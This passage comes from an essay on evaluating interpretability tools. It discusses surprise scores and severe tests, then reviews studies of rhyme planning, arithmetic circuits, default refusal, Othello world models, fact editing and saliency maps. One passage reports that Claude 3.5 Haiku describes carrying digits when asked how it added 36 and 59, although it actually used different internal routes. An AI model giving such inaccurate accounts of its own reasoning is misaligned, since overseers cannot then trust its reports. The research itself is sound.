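Tool B now comes out ahead, because it found four times as many truths as guessing would have, while tool A found not quite twice as many. But the evidence that tool B beats guessing is weaker. Someone whose guesses each had a 5% chance of surviving would get four or more survivors out of 20 about 1.6% of the time, whereas someone whose guesses each had a 50% chance would get 18 or more only about 0.02% of the time. A careful evaluator would want to test tool B on many more hypotheses.

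Random guessing is also too easy a baseline. A better one is a competent auditor who has black-box tests and the same number of hours, since that is usually the practical alternative to an interpretability tool. The evaluator has to count overlapping findings as one discovery. Even a surprising hypothesis can be too trivial to pursue, such as one about the exact punctuation that activates some obscure feature.

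### Whose expectations count

The probability p depends on who estimates it. In *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) combine Peirce's scattered remarks into a five-stage process. A person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, settles on one, and then keeps looking for cases that might overturn it. What the person already knows affects both what seems surprising and which explanations come to mind. An engineer who helped train a model may find nothing unusual in behavior that astonishes an outside auditor.

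A surprise score therefore needs a panel of people who know the field and the model but haven't seen the tool's results. They should write down their probabilities before anyone runs the tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate its probability. Reading a tool's fluent account of a model could have the same effect. If it raised the panel's probability for a hypothesis from 5% to 50%, the hypothesis's value would fall from 4.3 bits to 1. The tool's developers have an incentive to underestimate the probabilities, since they look better if their findings seem unexpected. To guard against both problems, an evaluator could mix the tool's hypotheses with hypotheses from other sources and not tell the panel which are which.

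The record should also state each hypothesis exactly and list the results that would count against it. Otherwise a vague hypothesis, such as the claim that a feature "relates to deception", can pass almost any test because people decide afterward what it meant.

Hoffman and colleagues argue that explaining is an activity, and that being an explanation isn't a property of a statement or an image. They conclude that explainable AI systems that "spoon feed" finished explanations to their users will have limited value. Most such systems explain one output at a time, without helping people explore when the AI works well and when it doesn't. They would give users the means to find this out for themselves and to share what they learn.

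Their case rests on Peirce, research into how experts reason, and earlier work with tutoring software. They did not run an experiment comparing exploratory tools with other tools. But if they are right, scoring a tool by itself makes little sense, because what people discover depends on what they do with its output. An evaluator should compare similar people working with and without the tool.

### Tests that a false hypothesis would fail

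Passing a test gives a hypothesis little support if the test was easy to pass. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false. If Lindsey and colleagues had only suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas example and seen the answer "Austin" disappear, the test would have been fairly weak, because damaging almost any important part of a model can ruin its answer. Replacing Texas with California, which produced "Sacramento", was a much more severe test, because random damage would hardly ever produce the capital of California. Lipton similarly mentions that a more precise prediction is less likely to come true by chance and so gives stronger support when it does.

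A hypothesis also gets little support from data it was built to fit. If a researcher reads 50 passages that activate a feature and writes a label to cover them, the label is guaranteed to fit those 50, whether or not it fits the next 50. Lipton thinks inference to the best explanation can help show why scientists should give more weight to data a hypothesis predicts than to data it was designed to accommodate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the accuracy of an explanation E as P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data available when it was devised, and its fruitfulness as P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data that were not available then. They compare these to a machine-learning model's performance on its training set and on a test set.

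Even a good test lets some false hypotheses through, and this matters most when the hypotheses are surprising. Of the 400 guesses with a 5% chance of being true, about 20 are true and 380 are false. Suppose every true hypothesis passes the test, along with 5% of the false ones. Then 20 true and 19 false hypotheses pass, so nearly half of the apparent discoveries are wrong. If each guess had a 50% chance of being true, only 10 of the 210 that passed would be false. Surprising hypotheses therefore need stricter tests than expected ones. If only 0.5% of false hypotheses passed, about two of the 22 apparent discoveries in the first case would be wrong.

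Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, developed a way to control such errors when asking which parts of an input affected a model's output. They aim to limit the false discovery rate, the average share of reported discoveries that are false. Their main method replaces one part of the input with a plausible substitute and runs the model again, repeating this K times. If the output is at least as extreme as the original in m of those runs, the p-value for that part of the input is:

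(1 + m) / (K + 1)

With 99 substitutions and no output as extreme as the original, the p-value is 0.01. The method then applies a standard correction for the number of parts tested, which keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen level if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

They also developed a faster, approximate version, which they compared with LIME, a popular explanation method, on a photograph of two impalas that a model had labelled correctly. LIME highlighted the impala on the left, and the new method highlighted the one on the right. The model's confidence hardly changed when Burns and colleagues replaced the impala on the left with background, but it dropped sharply when they replaced the one on the right. Someone looking at LIME's result would probably have accepted it, because the highlighted region did contain an impala.

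These are black-box methods, but the same reasoning applies to an auditor who tests thousands of SAE features and reports the few with the largest effects. Burns and colleagues warn that choosing the variables with the largest measured effects leads people to overestimate those effects, a problem known as the "winner's curse". The auditor should therefore measure the chosen features again on new prompts. A low false discovery rate, like a high survival rate, gives no information about missed flaws.

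### Criteria for a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework is for comparing explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal explanations of what networks compute. They require every explanation to meet four conditions before anyone considers how good it is:

- It concerns the model itself and not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist inside the model.
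- It gives a step-by-step causal chain.
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

They then take a longer list of virtues from several philosophical traditions and treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" as the most important for choosing between explanations. The last of these comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if people cannot easily adjust it to fit whatever data turn up. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it this score:

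hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Here Acc(E) is the accuracy defined above and k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. Suppose a researcher says that a feature detects French text and then finds that it also responds to English sentences about Quebec. Adding "or Quebec" makes the explanation more accurate but also more complex. If the score still rises, the original explanation was not hard to vary.

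Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to rate four methods. SAEs do well on falsifiability, but some of their features have little effect on the model's output and so act as adjustable extras. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit explanations identify the connected components that perform a task. They give good causal accounts but usually treat each task separately. Clustering inputs or activations simplifies a model but doesn't explain what causes its behavior. Compact proofs use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the model, and better explanations allow shorter proofs of tighter guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider this method promising, but nobody yet knows how to use it to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

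These ratings are judgments about which virtues each method considers. They do not measure how often its explanations proved correct or how many hypotheses it led people to. The framework mostly fits the justification standard, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi choose virtues they think indicate truth. Fruitfulness is the virtue closest to the discovery standard, since it includes whether an explanation is useful beyond the problem that prompted it.

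It is unclear whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be true. Dellsén argues that this depends on the subject, and that scientists sometimes have reason to expect a complicated answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may have memorized some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A true account of such behavior would be long and untidy. An auditor can still sensibly test a simple hypothesis first, because it usually takes less work to test, but its simplicity may be a poor reason to believe it.

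## Case report: how a language model was found to plan its rhymes

In their rhyming study, Lindsey and colleagues first stated what they expected. The tool then led them to a different idea, which other groups have since tested on other models. The study began with a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

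The second line has to make sense and also end with a rhyme. A model that writes one token at a time could improvise by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also plan by choosing one or more possible endings first and then writing a line that leads to one of them. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and features for meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

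### What the attribution graph suggested

The researchers started from the output "rabbit" and traced the influences on it backward through their replacement model, which had 30 million features. An important part of the circuit was at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Those activated features near the end of the second line that promote the output "rabbit".

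A second graph started from the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features, which helped activate a group of features that are active before phrases such as "like a". This suggested that the model had chosen a comparison so that the line could end with "rabbit".

Because the replacement model only approximates Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used the graphs to form hypotheses about the real model. They had three to test: that at the newline the model represents candidate words for the end of the next line, that these representations help determine the line's last word, and that they also shape the words leading up to it.

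### What the interventions added

The interventions changed activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a different line that led to "habit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line omits the comparison as well as the rabbit, as expected from the second graph.

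In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They did this at one token at a time and measured the probability of the final word. Only steering at the newline changed it. This control is useful because a strong enough push toward "green" might have produced the word wherever it was applied.

Those results all concern one couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues also injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If every poem received both words, that is 35 successes in 50 attempts, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 56% to 81%. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and a line ending in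 "a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was. A poem about moonlight would hardly ever end with a rabbit without the injection, so this was a severe test of whether the features can control the ending. The scoring may have been a little generous, since one of the successes shown for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare".

The 25-poem test shows that injecting a planned-word feature can control the ending. It doesn't show that the model had a plan of its own in those poems, and neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used a plan comes from suppressing features that were already active, as in the carrot couplet.

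The graph and the interventions were not fully independent, because the researchers suppressed and injected features from the same dictionary they had used to build the graph. However, they had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, and the outcome was ordinary text that anyone could read. Suppressing a mislabelled "rabbit" feature would have been unlikely to produce sensible lines ending in "habit".

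### The study's limits

Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their dictionary may lack features for some words, or that the model may not always plan. Because a poem with no planned-word feature looks the same in both cases, the study cannot establish how often the model plans.

The couplet was also selected from the successes of a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often the hypotheses the tool suggests are right.

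Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the study reports neither the steering strength nor a baseline probability for the injected word. Both omissions make the study harder to repeat. In Jacopin's own experiments on small models, the best steering strength varied 25-fold between setups, and in one setup, injecting a different feature changed the measured effect about 10,000-fold.

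The biggest obstacle is that Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights or the feature dictionary, so outside researchers can only look for the same mechanism in other models.

### Whether other models plan at the newline

Maar and colleagues used a much simpler method to test 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". For each pair of families, they averaged the model's activations at one token over 85 lines from each family and subtracted one average from the other. They then steered the model from one rhyme to the other by adding 1.5 times this difference to the activation at the same token in a new poem. The main measure was how often the second line then ended in the target rhyme.

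Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Google's open models Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and present from 1 billion parameters upward. Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence for that. A model that improvises could attend back to that word when it needs a rhyme, so changing the activation there would change the rhyme even if the model had made no plan. The newline is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved or computed any rhyme information found there.

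*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) showed that a model may not use information even when it is present at the newline. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes did much better at the newline than at the tokens after it. Ma and Rui then replaced the newline's activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme to the other poem's in up to 63% of samples, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but replacing the activation at the last word did change the rhyme.

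A researcher with only the probes would have had the same reason to suspect planning at the newline in all three models. The suspicion would have been worth testing but wrong for two of them. Size alone does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. But the newline may not be the only route. When Maar and colleagues stopped the same model from attending to only the newline or only the last word, it could still plan its rhymes well. It failed only when they blocked both.

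### A replication that changed on closer inspection

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports what at first looked like a successful replication in small models, with about 1 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. The experiment suppressed one rhyme and injected another at each token in turn. As in the original study, the effect was concentrated at a single token. In the larger model, steering there raised the probability of the word "around" from almost zero to 46%.

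But that token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. Jacopin had supplied the rest of the line, so the model had nothing left to plan. A July 2026 correction acknowledged the difference and reported that steering at the newline had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

Jacopin then ran a fairer test in which the prompt stopped at the newline and the model had to write the whole line. Steering toward "around" at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples from one setup. This changed the next word but did not redirect the rhyme or change anything else that resembled a plan. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original "about".

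The feature dictionary might have missed the plan, so Jacopin replaced the newline's entire activation, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem whose third line had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily explain. Jacopin describes the result as a boundary condition and not a refutation, which is fair because the largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters and the original claim was about a far larger one.

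In the small models, then, the tests supported the hypothesis that steering works at only one token. But only steering that worked at the newline, before the model writes the line, would have been evidence of planning, and steering failed there.

### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if it meets two conditions. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

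To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took couplets that models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", a model might still produce "trick", even though the first line, which ended in "brick", is gone. In all 23 models, the replacement word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. The earlier words of a line therefore carried some information about its ending.

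Hanna and Ameisen got a less favorable result with Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the largest model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It normally rhymed about 60% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the steered line and the original line, and steered the model toward the new rhyme as it completed each one. It produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so although steering had changed the line, it had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

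Their feature graphs suggest that this is because Qwen3 writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that mark the end of a line of poetry cause the model to retrieve the rhyme from the first line. This is close to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen did find features that prepare for a short phrase, such as "in the night". Setting up a rhyme a few words ahead could be enough to raise scores on Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen also found planning in a simpler task. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model had features representing "accountant" before it chose "an" over "a", and suppressing such features made it worse at choosing "an".

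Planning a rhyme also differs from planning a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to make models end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse. This changed the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhyme families had. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. That would fit the result from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it also differs from the open models in training and design, so size is only one possible explanation.

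### A repeat on Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet in 2026 with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool, an NLA. At the newline, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. It also included phrases that were not in the prompt, such as one about painting in a white jacket. The researchers look for recurring themes in such descriptions and do not rely on every detail.

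To test the apparent plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both descriptions back into activations and used the difference between them to steer the model at the newline. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in a line that ended with "a ferocious mouse".

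The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the NLA may reconstruct it imperfectly. The success rate can't be compared with the earlier 70%, because that figure came from a different method and a sample of 25 poems.

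The repeat makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one feature dictionary. It is weaker as an independent replication, because some of the same Anthropic researchers worked on both studies and reused the same couplet. That couplet had been public since March 2025, so the newer model could have memorized the "rabbit" rhyme from its training data. The repeat was also not a new discovery, since the researchers already knew what to look for and where.

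### Whose expectations the finding overturned

A skeptic could say that the finding surprised Anthropic's team more than it should have. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier signs of planning. Researchers had found that a chess-playing network represented future moves, and that language models' activations sometimes contain information about tokens the models have yet to write. One study had found that the newlines between paragraphs carry information about the topic of the next paragraph. Someone who knew this work might have thought rhyme planning fairly likely and checked the newline first. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported, with suitable caution, that the finding contradicted conventional wisdom "in at least some quarters".

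Hanna and Ameisen defend the result as novel because earlier work on language models was largely observational, while Lindsey and colleagues provided causal evidence. The distinction is important, as the unused rhyme information in Qwen3 and Llama shows. But it may be too sharp, because Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier work that also intervened on predictions of future tokens. The defense also doesn't address the objection that the idea was already expected, since better evidence for planning only makes the claim more justified.

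Lindsey and colleagues reply, more relevantly, that even if planning in general was no surprise, someone still has to guess the details that make a hypothesis testable. They concede that a computer could find some details, such as the token or layer where something happens, by trying every option. The newline is one such detail. It would have been harder to guess that the model held two whole words as candidates, or that "rabbit" led it to write a comparison.

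Nobody can say how surprising the finding was, because nobody recorded predictions beforehand. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not preregister their hypotheses or run a blinded comparison, and they call their judgment subjective. On the surprise score, the finding would score 4.3 bits for a team that had given it a 5% chance, but only 1.7 bits for a field that had given it 30%.

The tool could still have been useful if the idea was only mildly surprising, provided it saved time. Lindsey and colleagues report that the main mechanisms in a graph can stand out within ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear in one or two hours. With insight on a quarter of prompts, each success would take perhaps four to eight hours if failures take as long, not counting follow-up tests. Training the feature dictionary takes additional time, which Maar and colleagues estimate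 at days on an expensive GPU even for a model of modest size.

Maar and colleagues' own steering method needs far fewer resources, and it could have tested the planning hypothesis without a feature dictionary. But they developed it after the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, which they credit as their inspiration. The method's success shows that a simple technique was enough to test the idea once someone had it. We don't know how long researchers would have taken to think of looking for a planned rhyme without the graph.

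## Other findings that overturned expectations, and some that were later overturned

Rhyme planning was one of several cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked differently from what people might have guessed. Two others concern how the model adds numbers and why it sometimes declines to answer. Researchers have had longer to test older surprising findings about other models, and they have revised or overturned some of them.

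### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes two ways the model might have added 36 and 59. It could have memorized the answer or used the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes instead. On one route, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for the last digits led to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, then to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

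When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so anyone relying only on the model's explanation would have got the mechanism wrong. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do arithmetic.

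One severe test, like the swap from Texas to California, used text that did not look like arithmetic. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references, which could have meant that its label was wrong. But in one reference, to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model was about to write the year of publication, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

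Other models also seem to handle the last digit separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched four open models for groups of neurons that respond to the ones, tens or hundreds digit. They copied one group's activations from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so copying the ones group from the second sum into the first should give 573, and it did. Over 200 pairs of sums, copying the ones group in Llama 3 8B produced the intended answer 51% of the time, compared with 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the larger Llama 3 70B were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

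These results support the last-digit route better than the approximate one, because Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups for the tens and hundreds where Lindsey and colleagues had found a rough estimate of the whole sum. The main experiments left out sums that need carrying, such as 36 + 59, although a follow-up on Llama 3 8B suggested that those use the same mechanisms. The general idea was not entirely new, since Baeumel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues arguing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of simple heuristics and no coherent algorithm.

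An attribution graph does not guarantee that anyone will notice the mechanism it contains. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automatic system that groups the features in a graph and names each group. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 group names described an arithmetic mechanism. Most named visible parts of the problem, such as digits or the plus sign. The groups still scored well on the usual measures of label quality. A label like "plus sign" can be accurate without suggesting a hypothesis worth testing.

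### Declining to answer by default

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions unless something suppresses that default. This was unexpected because language models are known for making things up, which suggests that they answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model responded with an apology. When they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

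The default is specific to the assistant role. The model guessed pickleball when asked to continue plain text containing the same unknown name, outside a conversation.

Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

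The account also helps explain why the model, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the same model answered that it could not name one.

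An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find features for known and unknown people and things, and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as answerable. The evidence for the recognition signal is therefore fairly strong. The claim that declining is the default has less support, since it comes from the graphs and interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A game board that looked nonlinear

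Othello is played by two people on an eight-by-eight board. Players capture opposing pieces by trapping them in a line between two of their own, and captured pieces change color. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. The lists didn't describe the board, so the model might have learned only patterns in them. But the researchers recovered the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when they altered the positions represented there, its predicted moves changed to match.

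The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, which was a problem for tools that look for concepts as directions. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, identified the state of a square (black, white or empty) at most 75% of the time. Always guessing the most likely state at that point in the game scored about 62%. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, reached 98.7%.

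Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to linear probes and changed the labels. They asked whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99.6%. The model plays both sides, so a piece's color depends on two facts at once:

| Player to move | Owner of the piece | Color of the piece |
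|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | Black |
| Black | Opponent | White |
| White | Player to move | White |
| White | Opponent | Black |

Suppose the activations contain one number that is +1 for the mover's own piece and −1 for an opponent's, and another that is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The piece's color is then the product of the two numbers, +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers equals their product in all four cases, so a linear probe for color fails even though each fact is stored as a single number. The difficulty arose because people labeled pieces by color rather than by whether they belonged to the mover.

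Nanda and colleagues tested the new reading by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations in 1,000 game positions to change the owner of one piece. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with the original study's more elaborate method.

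So the claim that the model represents the board still stood, but the representation took a different form than first reported. The new reading also led to another unexpected finding, a linear representation of which pieces had just changed color. From about the middle of the game, however, the model often arrived at the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board, so it may also use some shortcut.

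Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout and represent it in similar ways. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a single-layer model contained a linear representation of the board and did not use it to choose moves, much as Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 did not use the rhyme information at the newline.

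The belief that circuits made of individual neurons are too large to be useful, which was one reason for building SAEs, has also weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of scoring each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B accounted for nearly all of its ability to match verbs to subjects. Small circuits are easier to study, but their neurons may not each have one clear meaning.

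### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

If a model gets a fact wrong, it seems sensible to find where the fact is stored and change it there. Causal tracing is one way to find it. Researchers add random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer outputs "Seattle" as its location. They then restore the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that bring "Seattle" back seem to hold the fact. ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a model's weights, edits the early-to-middle layers because of results from causal tracing.

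Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well ROME worked there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

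ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But they got the same result with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. Tracing and editing were related only in a version of the editing task designed to resemble tracing, and even there, picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results. They still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where information is, so a tool can be right about a model without helping with the task people wanted it for.

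In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the right place in a model. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as the likely location of truthfulness. Editing those heads with a standard steering method made the model's answers much more truthful than editing random heads did, which most people would have taken as confirmation that the probes had found the right heads.

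Then they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Random sets worked about as well as the chosen set, and as well as training the whole model to be truthful. Of 24 single heads they picked at random, five worked as well on their own, and none of those five had stood out on the probes. The first comparison had favored the chosen heads only because the steering method suited them.

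This weakens a common kind of test, including some interventions researchers have used to confirm findings from interpretability tools, because an edit optimized to produce a behavior may succeed almost anywhere in the model. The tests of addition are less vulnerable because the researchers swapped in activity the model produces on other sums and predicted a specific wrong answer, without training the swap to produce 1998 or 573.

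Whether localization helps with editing now seems to depend on the method and the task. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that choosing individual neurons gives better edits than methods that rely on causal tracing, with less damage to similar facts but some loss of fluency. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that localization reportedly does far better than random choice for removing knowledge from a model. It suggests this is because factual knowledge sits mainly in MLP layers, where the relevant components tend to stay the same during further training. The components behind skills that depend on attention change more, so localization done before training may be out of date by the end.

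### Saliency maps that barely depended on the model

A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. If a network labels a photograph "cat" and the map highlights the ears, a reader might conclude that the network recognizes cats by their ears. Researchers often judged saliency methods by whether the maps looked sensible.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made a new saliency map each time. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely once that learning is gone. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize, and compared the resulting maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

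Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Some other methods gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, but the values behind the picture no longer matched the original ones in which pixels counted for the decision and which counted against it.

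Failing such a test is damaging even by the discovery standard, which tolerates frequent errors, because a map that stays the same when the model changes can't provide leads about the model. People might still get ideas from the map, just as they might from the photograph itself.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the test's results depend on the images. When a picture contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, highlighting the right object and giving a visibly different map for a random network. The original result still shows that the method can produce convincing maps of an untrained network, but not that it is always insensitive to what a network has learned. The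 test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps from a new image classifier and found that they changed a great deal, as they should.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use saliency maps to warn against trusting a method because its results are intuitively appealing. Edges stand out to people, and methods based on gradients emphasize edges, so the maps gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear" whether or not it was true. They also cite two experiments with human participants. In one, seeing saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, and in the other it helped only slightly.

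Their other main example is explaining a neuron by generating the image that activates it most. They borrow an illustration of a neuron that responds to random static. The generated image could be a plain gray square, which looks nothing like the static that activates the neuron in practice.

Leavitt and Morcos still want researchers to use intuition as a source of hypotheses, but to state those hypotheses in falsifiable form and test them, with a different method if necessary. This is close to the discovery standard, but it also requires researchers to check the tool itself before they rely on its leads.

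### Features that change meaning with the data

A feature's label may not apply beyond the texts that suggested it, though people usually expect it to. In the BERT study described earlier, a direction's apparent meaning changed with the texts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had found using text formatted as chats, and that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

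Lee and colleagues use an invented example to explain how this can happen. Suppose every doctor in a collection of texts is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent either doctors or men, and reading more of the collection won't show which. The difference matters to someone checking a translation model for bias. If the neuron represents doctors and makes the model choose masculine words, the model is stereotyping, but if it represents men, the model may just be getting the grammar right.

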